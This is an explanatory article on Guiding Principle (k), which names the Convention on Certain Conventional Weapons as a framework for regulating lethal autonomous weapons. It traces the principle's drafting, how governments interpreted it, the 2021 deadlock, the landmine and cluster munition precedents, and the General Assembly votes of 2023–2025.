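# Guiding Principle (k): the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the framework for lethal autonomous weapons

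## What the principle says and how it was adopted, 2013–2019

Guiding Principle (k) is the last of eleven non-binding statements about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the diplomatic term for weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, endorsed all eleven in November 2019. Most of the principles concern the weapons and the people answerable for them. The first is that international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armed forces may fight and what weapons they may use, applies fully to LAWS. Others cover human responsibility, legal reviews of new weapons and safeguards against hacking. Principle (k) concerns the forum in which states should deal with LAWS.

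*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reprints the full list of guiding principles. According to (k), the CCW "offers an appropriate framework for dealing with the issue" of LAWS and the new technologies behind them, "within the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". The sentence goes on to describe the Convention as seeking a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Military necessity is the idea in international humanitarian law that a force may do what a legitimate military purpose requires, unless the law forbids it.

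The guiding principles do not bind states as a treaty would. They came from a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body open to every CCW party, and the Group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A state that later decided the CCW was the wrong place would break no legal obligation, but other states would expect it to explain why it had not objected to principle (k) when a single objection would have blocked it.

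The list's political weight was disputed from the start. France and Germany, which had proposed a political declaration on LAWS in 2017, presented the list in 2019 as that declaration, under the title "11 Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". Article 36 (2019), a British group that campaigns on weapons law, called this a reframing. The Group's own draft report suggests that the list was still a working text. PAX's *Convergence* (2019) records that the report recommended that the experts consider the principles, which they "may further develop and elaborate".

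### How the Convention works

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), or CCW, itself contains almost no rules about weapons. It is a framework treaty that sets out how states join, amend and leave it, and the prohibitions are in attached protocols. UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Under Article 4, a state that joins the treaty must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. UNODA counted 126 parties in July 2023, of which 119 had accepted the protocol on fragments and only 97 the one on explosive remnants. By 2026 the Convention had 128 parties. A protocol on LAWS would likewise bind only the states that accepted it, and it would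 enter into force six months after the twentieth state did so.

This design is the best argument for the "appropriate framework" claim, because states can regulate another weapon without reopening the treaty. They have done so twice, adopting a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, which UNODA describes as a ban on a weapon before anyone had used it, and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The word "framework" was used in this sense well before anyone applied it to autonomous weapons. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called the Convention "an important framework" for new humanitarian concerns about conventional weapons in his foreword to the organization's 2004 edition of the treaty text, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*.

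The Convention's scope has also grown. As adopted in 1980, it covered wars between states and the wars of national liberation that the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions treats as international. In 2001 the parties amended Article 1 to cover civil wars, and the amendment entered into force in 2004. It excludes riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict, so police use of an autonomous weapon in peacetime lies outside the Convention. Under the amendment, protocols adopted after 1 January 2002 may apply, exclude or modify this scope, so the parties could choose the scope of a LAWS protocol.

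Under Article 8, any party may at any time propose a new protocol on a category of conventional weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies the other parties and asks whether they want a conference. If "a majority, that shall not be less than eighteen" of them agree, the Secretary-General must convene it promptly. The minimum of eighteen mattered most when the treaty had just reached the twenty ratifications it needed, since a bare majority would then have been eleven. A majority of all 128 parties is 65. The invitation goes to all states, including those outside the CCW, and all who attend take full part in agreeing the protocol, whereas only parties may adopt amendments to the Convention. States may also take up proposals for new protocols at a Review Conference, which the parties usually hold every five years. The first of these produced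 the blinding-laser protocol.

So no single state can prevent the conference, but it is less clear whether one can prevent the protocol. Under Article 8, which does not contain the word "consensus", new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The states negotiating in 1980 adopted the Convention without a vote because they had failed to agree on how to vote. That precedent can be read to mean either that every later protocol needs consensus or that the voting rule was never settled. The rules of procedure do not clearly settle the question either. Formally, consensus among the CCW parties is more a tradition than an explicit procedural requirement. By contrast, the General Assembly gave the predecessor of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing negotiating body in Geneva, an explicit mandate to work by consensus (UNODA 2026).

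The position is simpler for the GGE, whose consensus rule is in writing. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) of that year's Meeting of High Contracting Parties (the treaty's name for its members) records the parties' decision that the Group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". The Group's recommendation for its 2019 session repeated the formula, and the parties used it again in the mandate they agreed in 2021. The requirement thus comes from the Group's mandate, which the parties could rewrite, although by their own custom they would need consensus to do so. Human Rights Watch complains in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) that one country can therefore block a proposal. This is somewhat odd because protocols are optional, so a state that would never have to accept a LAWS protocol can still keep the others from adopting one inside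 the CCW.

### From the first mandate to a list of ten

The CCW parties took up autonomous weapons in November 2013, when they decided to hold an informal meeting of experts the following year. The mandate for that meeting, as given in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, placed the topic in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention. The phrase reappeared in the later mandates and, nearly unchanged, in principle (k). The choice of forum had some support before it became a principle. Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN, writes in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that sixteen countries backed the CCW as the forum in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

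Three years of informal meetings followed, consisting mostly of presentations by outside experts, according to Just Security. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the GGE, which made the talks formal and focused them on the states' own views. Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain that the parties deliberately kept this mandate broad because, after three years, they still disagreed about what the problem was and what kind of response would suit it.

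By then some governments were already making a stronger form of the claim later adopted as principle (k). In October 2017 Argentina told the General Assembly that the CCW "offers the right framework to negotiate new instruments" on weapons such as LAWS, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York*. A month later the GGE met for the first time, under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* summarises the conclusions of the group's 2017 report, several of which became principles the next year, including the full application of IHL and the protection of civilian research. The 2017 report also described the CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue, so the idea predates the list of principles.

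The framework sentence became a principle in August 2018. The Group met that year in April and again from 27 to 31 August. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes successive drafts dated 29, 30 and 31 August and 1 September, which suggests that the conclusions took their final shape in a few days of hard bargaining. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten "Possible Guiding Principles", lettered (a) to (j), with the framework sentence as (j). Delegations described the list as an "early harvest" that they could update as the work went on.

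The report names no sponsor for the sentence. In the Chair's summary annexed to it, "delegations" in general reaffirmed that the CCW was suitable for continuing the discussions. Argentina's statement shows that at least one government had pressed the point in public, but not that Argentina drafted any text. A more likely explanation for the lack of a named sponsor is that the sentence required little compromise from any state. Austria, Brazil and Chile, which wanted a binding treaty, had asked for a mandate to negotiate it within the CCW. States that wanted no new law could accept a forum in which nothing would pass without their agreement.

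### From ten principles to eleven

In 2019 the Group met in March and August under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia. Before an informal meeting in May, he circulated a paper that arranged draft conclusions under each existing principle. Another paper, in June, put forward some points as possible new principles. The Group added only one, on human–machine interaction, which became (c) and moved each later principle down one letter.

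| 2018 | 2019 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | (a) | IHL applies fully |
| (b) | (b) | Human responsibility |
| – | (c) | Human–machine interaction |
| (c) | (d) | Accountability and chain of command |
| (d) | (e) | Legal review of new weapons |
| (e) | (f) | Safeguards, terrorism and proliferation |
| (f) | (g) | Risk assessment |
| (g) | (h) | Use of the technology to uphold IHL |
| (h) | (i) | No anthropomorphizing |
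| (i) | (j) | Peaceful uses |
| (j) | (k) | The CCW as framework |

The two lists have no other substantive differences. The Group carried over the framework sentence and the other nine principles word for word. It also dropped "possible" from the title, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin note, and kept the "without prejudice" clause. The framework sentence became a principle in 2018 and received the letter (k) in August 2019, in a report that the UN issued that September.

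The Meeting of High Contracting Parties of 13–15 November 2019 then endorsed the eleven guiding principles and attached them to its *Final report* (United Nations, 2019) as Annex 3. The annex still describes them as "affirmed by the Group", so the parties endorsed the experts' text without making it a declaration of their own. Article 36's *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* reports that the same meeting also gave the GGE ten more days of talks for 2020.

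### Reading the sentence closely

The phrase "an appropriate framework" allows for other frameworks. Diplomats who wanted exclusivity could have used "the", which Argentina had used in 2017. Although the original report is in English, the article is limited evidence because Russian, another official UN language, has no articles. "Offers" is more telling, because it describes something that states may take up but are not obliged to. "Dealing with" is looser still, since it covers anything from an exchange of views to a treaty.

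Elsewhere in the 2018 report, the Group was warmer about the CCW and more precise about its purpose. In paragraph 30 it called the Convention "an ideal platform" for "focused and participative discussions for reaching common understandings", because of its modular and evolutionary character, the balance it seeks and the range of participants it brings in. The paragraph does not mention negotiation. It also places the CCW within "the broader policy work internationally necessitated" by emerging technologies, so the Group assumed that other work would go on elsewhere.

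The words "within the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention" narrow the claim. The Convention deals with the use of conventional weapons in armed conflict, especially those that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. On a strict reading, the principle describes the CCW as an appropriate framework only for those aspects of LAWS, which do not include police use. Arms races and a lower threshold for going to war are less clear cases, because delegations discussed them in the GGE and the Convention's preamble expresses a wish to end the arms race and build confidence among states.

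The CCW's preamble supports the balance described in (k) only indirectly. Neither "balance" nor "military necessity" appears in it, and its language is mostly humanitarian, referring to the protection of civilians, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. But the preamble relies on the rule against weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and whether suffering is unnecessary depends on whether a military purpose required it. It also stresses that "the militarily significant States" should join, which implies rules that such states can accept. The protocols come closest to stating the balance expressly. Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". The description in (k) is thus a fair account of how the CCW's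 rules work, though it is an interpretation, and critics of autonomous weapons later objected to it.

The preamble is also relevant to the choice of forum. In it, the parties bear in mind that the General Assembly and the UN Disarmament Commission "may decide to examine the question of a possible broadening" of the Convention's prohibitions, and that the Committee on Disarmament, the forerunner of today's Conference on Disarmament, may consider further measures of its own. Examining a question is less than negotiating, and the passage gives the Assembly no power it would otherwise lack. But because the preamble names three other bodies that may take up weapons questions, it is difficult to argue from the Convention's purposes that such questions belong to the CCW alone.

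By affirming (k), states accepted that the CCW is a suitable place to work on LAWS and gave up the argument that the subject does not belong there. They did not promise to negotiate, adopt a protocol, finish by any date or stay away from other forums. The 2019 record confirms that participants understood (k) this way. Gjorgjinski quoted (k) in full near the beginning of the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), and later listed among the Group's options a legally binding instrument that "could take the form of a CCW protocol or a standalone treaty". He also wrote that "many delegations" continued to affirm the suitability of the CCW, where the previous year's summary had said "delegations".

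## How the principle was read, and the deadlock of 2021

In 2020 the Group's new chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments to explain in writing how they interpreted each of the eleven principles and applied them at home. The pandemic had put the year's meetings in doubt, and written commentaries let the work continue. Laura Bruun, who followed the Group that year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 23 papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement (a bloc of mostly developing countries) and civil society groups. Kārkliņš used these to compile a paper on "commonalities" with six points of agreement. The last, in Bruun's paraphrase, was that the CCW "continues to be the appropriate framework" for the subject. Bruun may have introduced the word "the" where principle (k) has "an", but several governments also used "the".

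### One forum, or one among several

In *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States called the Group "the appropriate multilateral forum" because delegations can bring technical, legal and military experts and compare their armed forces' practices, the states with relevant practice attend, and the Group adopts its reports by consensus. These are good reasons to hold discussions in the CCW, but they give no reason to expect a treaty from it, and the United States did not want one. In a statement to the Group that September, *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), it held that "form must follow function", meaning that states should settle the substance before deciding what kind of document to write.

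Canada (2022) also called the CCW "the appropriate forum" because the major military powers belong to it. Canada had committed to working for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it wanted more discussion before anyone called for a particular outcome. The UK Ministry of Defence (2021) considered the Group "the right forum" and thought a binding instrument would be counterproductive if it hampered legitimate technology.

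None of these three governments explicitly argued that other forums were improper, but Russia did. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), it called the CCW "an optimal forum" rather than "the" optimal forum, but described taking the topic elsewhere as "counterproductive". In the same paper, Russia opposed a binding instrument within the Group and treated even talks on rules of conduct as premature. It thus wanted the subject to stay in the CCW without producing new rules. In the General Assembly in October 2025, Russia repeated its objection to other forums, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026).

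Campaigners read the principle as conditional on results. In its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, accepted the CCW as a "useful forum" for working out common views. By September the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) was saying that if states could not launch treaty negotiations by the Review Conference of December 2021, they should find another forum. Among governments, Austria came close to this position. Bruun notes that on the day after the Group's September session closed, the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, used his speech to the General Assembly to invite all states to a meeting on the issue in Vienna. This was a proposal to meet outside the CCW, though it fell far short of a rival negotiation.

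Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Richard Moyes, had already made the fullest criticism of (k). Moyes pointed to the indefinite article in "an appropriate framework". He allowed that the Convention's attention to both military and humanitarian concerns might be useful, but states can bring those concerns to any forum they choose. He thought it "a very different question" whether the CCW's way of working could produce a meaningful result. He also found it a little sad that a body should adopt a statement of its own appropriateness as a principle, and heard in it "a flat note of insecurity".

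Moyes defended the original wording of (k) in July 2022. A *Working paper* (2022) by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden had proposed that the parties reaffirm the CCW as "the appropriate forum", "as affirmed in guiding principle k", and the chair's draft report took up the phrase. In *Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), he asked whether the seven states meant to reopen the guiding principles or had merely drafted loosely, and added that the CCW's work since 2019 had not "merited the upgrade". The draft's sentence does not appear in the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The European proposal also said that a framework on autonomous weapons "must be adopted" under the CCW, which goes further than (k), so it was not a delaying tactic.

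The conditional reading also goes beyond the text. Principle (k) does not set a date or tie states to the CCW, so the campaigners' deadline was a political judgement about when to leave.

### Whether "balance" is the right test

Some critics had a different objection to the second half of (k), which called for balancing military necessity against humanitarian considerations. Such balancing makes sense for problems of degree, such as how many civilians a weapon is likely to harm, but they think autonomous weapons raise a different kind of problem. Sri Lanka told the Group in September 2020 that the real issue was whether a machine should decide on a person's life or death, "irrespective of how precise the target may be", as Human Rights Watch (2021) records. The Campaign wanted a treaty to prohibit systems that target people, even under meaningful human control, because such systems would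 represent a person by data such as weight, heat or sound. *'Autonomous' weapons* (Minor, 2020) lists whether some systems are "fundamentally unacceptable" as one of the two main problems before states. If they are, their military advantage is irrelevant, just as torture is illegal however useful a confession would be.

The usual reply is that all of IHL rests on this balance. Israel, in a statement about the law of armed conflict in general, said that law seeks a balance between military necessity and humanity. On this account, states weigh the two when they make a rule, and the rule may be absolute, in which case a commander cannot plead necessity to override it. The ban on torture and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers fit this account as well as they fit the objection. The laser protocol, which China proposed in 2020 as a model for autonomous weapons, has no exception for cases where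 blinding the enemy would be useful.

The reply is legally correct, because a forum that balances military necessity against humanitarian considerations can still ban a weapon. The opening lines of the guiding principles even name "relevant ethical perspectives" among the things that should guide the Group. The difficulty is which considerations states are willing to weigh. Russia's 2021 paper denies that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience can be a sufficient ground for prohibiting a weapon, which excludes the argument from dignity at the outset. Russia also replaces military necessity with something broader. Its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General gave the Group the task of balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests", a phrase that could cover keeping a technological lead or protecting an arms programme. The European paper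 of 2022 cited (k) in support of a balance between humanitarian considerations and the need to allow progress in technologies with civilian as well as military uses. Neither defence interests nor technological progress is what military necessity means in IHL. Governments that oppose a ban can use the word "balance" to make their argument sound like settled law, although the word does not prevent a ban on ethical grounds.

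### The Sixth Review Conference

The Group was meant to hand agreed recommendations to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but it lost much of its time to a dispute about how to meet. Russia stayed away from the September 2020 session because some delegates took part online, and afterwards insisted that the session had "no official status". The November session did not take place, and the parties agreed a programme for 2021 only in April of that year, in writing. Bruun suggests that some states, Russia in particular, may have exploited the argument over formalities to stall the talks. The Group then met in three rounds, the last ending five days before the conference opened. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021), it could not agree on a report.

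The conference, which ran from 13 to 17 December, therefore had to settle the questions the experts had left unresolved. Supporters of a treaty asked it for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The United States instead proposed two years of work on a non-binding code of conduct, which found little support. Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing IHL applies, but other delegations thought the time for stocktaking had passed.

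Human Rights Watch says the four frustrated a majority of countries. It lists 40 that had called for new law. That is fewer than a third of the 125 parties the CCW then had. The list also includes Nigeria, which had signed the Convention but not ratified it, and China, which wanted to restrict only the use of the weapons. The claim of a majority depends on counting dozens more countries that had endorsed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. Counting them is a reasonable way to measure opinion, but a state that joins a bloc's statement may not be ready to negotiate.

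Under the resulting mandate, the Group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention". Human Rights Watch called the mandate vague and, when quoting it, left out the phrase about existing protocols, which the treaty's supporters could count as a small gain. The phrase allowed states to table a draft protocol, as eleven of them, led by Argentina, did in 2022, but it did not oblige anyone to negotiate over the draft. The parties also gave the Group ten days of meetings for the year.

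Campaigners had said they would seek another route if the deadline passed. Steve Goose, then arms director at Human Rights Watch, concluded that countries needed "to pursue a different avenue". The organization pointed to the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which groups of willing states had negotiated outside the CCW.

### Landmines: a weak protocol, then a ban

The CCW's original Protocol II of 1980 included rules on mines, but they were loose and did not cover civil wars, where mines were doing much of their damage. The First Review Conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 to tighten the rules, failed to agree, and resumed in Geneva the next year. On 3 May 1996 the parties adopted Amended Protocol II, which extended the rules to civil wars and required anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Those used outside marked and guarded areas also had to destroy or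 deactivate themselves after a time. States could put off some of these requirements for nine years. As SIPRI notes, the result fell short of a ban, and a parallel process outside the CCW followed.

At the end of a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty on anti-personnel mines that had yet to be negotiated. Austria supplied a draft. Negotiators adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines, and it entered into force in March 1999.

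The Ottawa treaty peaked at 166 parties in 2025. Five neighbours of Russia then left: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, which reduced the membership to about 160. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and prevents a state at war from completing a withdrawal until the war ends.

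### Cluster munitions: a ban, then no protocol

Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then behave much like mines. Israel's heavy use of them in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 put them on the agenda of the CCW's Third Review Conference that November. The conference would not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced a separate process to negotiate one. Forty-six states endorsed the aim of a ban in Oslo in February 2007, 107 adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 signed it in Oslo in December. It entered into force in August 2010. About 110 states now belong to it, and Lithuania became the first to leave in March 2025.

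Meanwhile the CCW parties had opened talks on a protocol of their own. The draft before the Fourth Review Conference in November 2011 would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980 and permitted many newer ones, with a transition period of up to twelve years. The United States pressed for it, with support from other large holders of the weapon. About 50 states, most of them members of the new convention, refused, arguing that the protocol would legitimize what they had just banned. Unusually, it was supporters of a ban who blocked consensus, and the CCW has no protocol on cluster munitions.

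### What the precedents are worth

People who want a separate treaty on autonomous weapons argue first that no single state could block it. The Oslo conference of 1997, which could decide by a two-thirds majority, supports this. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay, and left when it got neither. Under a consensus rule, the other governments would have had to accept its terms or give up the treaty.

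Speed also favours the separate route. The mine ban took eleven months from Axworthy's invitation to an agreed text, and the cluster munition ban took fifteen months from the first Oslo meeting. By the end of 2021, the CCW had discussed autonomous weapons for eight years. But mines and cluster bombs were old weapons of known design, and surgeons had treated their victims for decades. Governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. The Netherlands observed in 2020 that the Group had made least progress on a shared understanding of the concept. A separate process would help here too, because a vote can settle a definition when consensus cannot, but it would probably take longer than the mine ban did.

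The Campaign expects a clear prohibition to stigmatise the banned weapons, so that even states outside the treaty hesitate to use them. The evidence for this is mixed. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016 and cited the political climate among its reasons. Russia, which never joined the Ottawa treaty, told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe around 2020 that its mine clearance and its ratification of Amended Protocol II contributed to that treaty's aims, which suggests that it did not consider the treaty irrelevant. Yet after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia laid anti-personnel mines there on a very large scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines in 2024. Stigma affected procurement and diplomatic language in the years before the invasion, but it did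 not prevent these decisions once a large war made the weapons seem useful. The five departures from the Ottawa treaty suggest that members, too, find the ban harder to keep when a neighbour they fear has not accepted it.

The central argument against a separate treaty is that the main military powers would stay out. The four states that Human Rights Watch blamed for the outcome in 2021 belong to neither ban, and China doesn't either. All five have accepted Amended Protocol II, which is the best evidence that the CCW can obtain something from them, though not very much. But some military powers did join both bans, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, even though their ally the United States did not. Bruun names Australia, France and Japan among the states working to develop autonomous weapons, so a separate treaty would not necessarily be limited to countries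 that have none. It is doubtful that those three governments would give up a weapon they expect to matter in future wars as readily as they gave up mines, and in 2020 none of them favoured opening treaty negotiations.

A process outside the CCW can win United States support when its commitments are weaker. Article 36 records that at the meeting that endorsed principle (k), some delegations thought the CCW was not the right framework for addressing explosive weapons in towns and cities. Ireland took up that subject separately, and in 2022 more than 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding political declaration in Dublin.

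The order of the agreements also matters. The weak protocol on mines came before the ban, and it still applies to powers that rejected the ban. For cluster munitions, the ban came first and its members then blocked the weaker protocol, so no treaty rule specific to cluster munitions binds those same powers. States that negotiated a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW would eventually have to choose, as the 50 states did in 2011, whether to accept or block a weaker protocol within it.

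## The General Assembly takes up autonomous weapons, 2022–2025

After the Sixth Review Conference, states seeking another forum turned to the UN General Assembly in New York, and did not yet start a treaty process among willing states. Austria took the lead. In October 2022, it read a joint statement to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states, expressing concern about autonomous weapons and calling for internationally agreed rules and limits. Austria then proposed a resolution in each of the next three years. Unlike a joint statement, which represents only the governments that sign it, a resolution can put a subject on the Assembly's agenda and give the UN's staff work to do.

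Every UN member sits on the First Committee, which votes on drafts in the autumn. The Assembly then votes again in plenary, usually in December. The two counts differ because delegations miss votes or change their position in between. The figures below give votes for, against and abstentions.

| Year | Main request | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
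| 2024 | Consultations in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | Completion, in the CCW, of elements for an instrument | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

### From a report to consultations

In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, the Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons, "in particular through the Group of Governmental Experts". This wording gives priority to the CCW but leaves room for other forums, much as "an appropriate framework" does in principle (k). The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect the views of governments, international organizations, campaigners, scientists and industry, and placed the subject on the following year's agenda.

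The committee had voted on this text paragraph by paragraph, as the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records. Nobody opposed the paragraph that favoured the GGE, but twelve states abstained on it. They included Russia, China, India and Israel, and all four told the same meeting that the CCW was the right place for the subject. South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on the request for a report, objecting that the CCW's parties had already made their views known in Geneva and that the report would cost money.

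Guterres published the report in the summer of 2024 and repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026. That autumn Austria introduced another draft resolution, which had 27 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and provided for informal consultations in New York in 2025. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it in plenary. The fifteen abstainers included China, India, Israel and Türkiye, as well as six states that face a Russian military threat: Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states.

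Russia saw the consultations as the start of a rival process. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) accused the sponsors of using inclusivity as a pretext for "a parallel discussion track". The meeting that opened on 12 May 2025 does not fit that description well. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), one of its first items was a briefing by the GGE's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, and both China and the United States spoke in the discussion. In his speech, which the Dutch government published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, In den Bosch invited countries outside the CCW to attend the Group as observers "or even better, accede".

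### The 2025 resolution

Austria and 30 co-sponsors submitted the third draft resolution. The committee approved it on 6 November 2025 with 156 states in favour, and the plenary adopted it on 1 December with 164 in favour. The resolution's preamble welcomed the "substantial progress" in the GGE and noted Guterres's call for treaty negotiations and his remark that work in the CCW was moving in the right direction.

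Two of the four operative paragraphs of resolution 80/57 concern the CCW. In one, the Assembly stressed the need to address autonomous weapons "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention", which is nearly the wording of principle (k). In the other, it called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the set of elements that the GGE was developing for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution provided for very little further work in New York. The Assembly encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", without saying where or when, and kept the item on its agenda for 2026.

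Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this "extremely disappointing", because most countries wanted negotiations and the sponsors had not even asked for a second round of consultations. None of the three resolutions attempted to replace the CCW, though the complaint would be fair if that were the Assembly's role. Each treated the Assembly as a complement to the CCW talks in Geneva, and the third, which came as the GGE's mandate entered its last year, left nearly all the work to those talks.

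Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records the votes on individual paragraphs. No delegation requested a separate vote on the paragraph that echoes Guiding Principle (k). The paragraph calling for completion of the elements drew five votes against and fourteen abstentions in plenary, more opposition than any other paragraph voted on separately. That paragraph asked for nothing outside the CCW, so objections to the forum cannot explain the opposition. Its mention of negotiations is the more likely cause.

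### How governments explained their votes

The committee's 2023 meeting produced the fullest set of explanations of vote. India, Israel and Poland all endorsed the CCW but voted differently. India voted against the draft, calling the CCW "the appropriate forum", with a view to "a balance between military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". This closely follows the wording of principle (k), but with "the" in place of "an". Israel abstained, and praised the CCW as the main forum able to strike "the appropriate balance between military and humanitarian considerations". Poland said that other forums neglect this balance, but voted in favour because the draft tied the subject to the GGE "in a satisfactory manner".

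China and Türkiye abstained. China thought that new discussions in the Assembly would harm the existing process. Türkiye acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the draft to emphasize the CCW but still saw a risk of "a parallel and competing process". Australia, Japan and South Korea voted in favour, although Australia and Japan called the CCW the most appropriate forum and South Korea called it the "central and unique" one. A government's view of the CCW is therefore a poor guide to how it voted. Supporters expected the Secretary-General's report to feed into the GGE's work, while opponents expected the Assembly to draw work away from the GGE.

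Russia made the strongest claim, with the least support from the text. It called the GGE "the only and best forum" and said, incorrectly, that the eleven guiding principles had reaffirmed this; principle (k) leaves room for other forums. Russia repeated the argument in 2024, calling the CCW "the only optimal" platform and again citing the guiding principles. In 2021 it had used the weaker phrase "an optimal forum".

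### The change in the American vote

The United States supported the 2023 resolution in committee and in plenary. It said then that the CCW was a "uniquely appropriate forum", that it would not back a parallel process, and that the Secretary-General's report could help the GGE. It almost certainly voted in favour again in 2024, since it was not among the three opponents or the fifteen abstainers. In December 2025 it voted against, with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

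American policy on the forum had hardly changed. During the 2025 session the United States still described the GGE as "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS", yet it rejected a text that deferred to the CCW more than the one it had supported two years earlier.

Two things had changed. The 2025 text looked forward to negotiations, which the United States had considered premature in 2023, and the new administration was hostile to UN work on artificial intelligence in general. In its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It had supported a similar resolution the year before, as Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This parallel makes the administration's hostility a plausible explanation for the change on autonomous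 weapons too, though the statement concerned only the military AI resolution.

Other governments also changed their votes. India voted against in 2023, abstained in 2024, and did neither in 2025. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. Argentina voted in favour in 2023 and reminded the committee of the draft protocol it had proposed with other states in the CCW. In 2025, under a new government, it abstained.

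### The case for New York

The first argument for using the Assembly is its wider membership. More than sixty UN members do not belong to the CCW. One of them, Indonesia, welcomed the 2023 resolution as a step towards a dialogue that would include these states. Egypt, which has signed the Convention but not ratified it, called the UN the most inclusive and equitable platform for making rules on autonomous weapons.

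Russia and in den Bosch both answered that the GGE already admits observers. Brazil, which chaired the Group in 2022 and 2023, confirmed that observer states and non-governmental organizations participate actively, but only the parties can join or block a consensus. Other states can accede, as Singapore did in 2024, but few countries will take on a treaty and two of its protocols to join one discussion. Only 96 states attended the May consultations in New York, about half the UN's membership and fewer than the CCW has parties. Malaysia, which has not joined the CCW, was among those that welcomed the talks, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025).

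The more important difference is that the General Assembly votes, while the GGE works by consensus. No more than six states opposed any of the three resolutions, but in Geneva any one of them that belongs to the CCW could have blocked the same text. Russia regards the consensus rule as the GGE's merit and insisted in 2023 that the Group keep to it. The rule also gives states that want a treaty a reason to pursue one outside the CCW.

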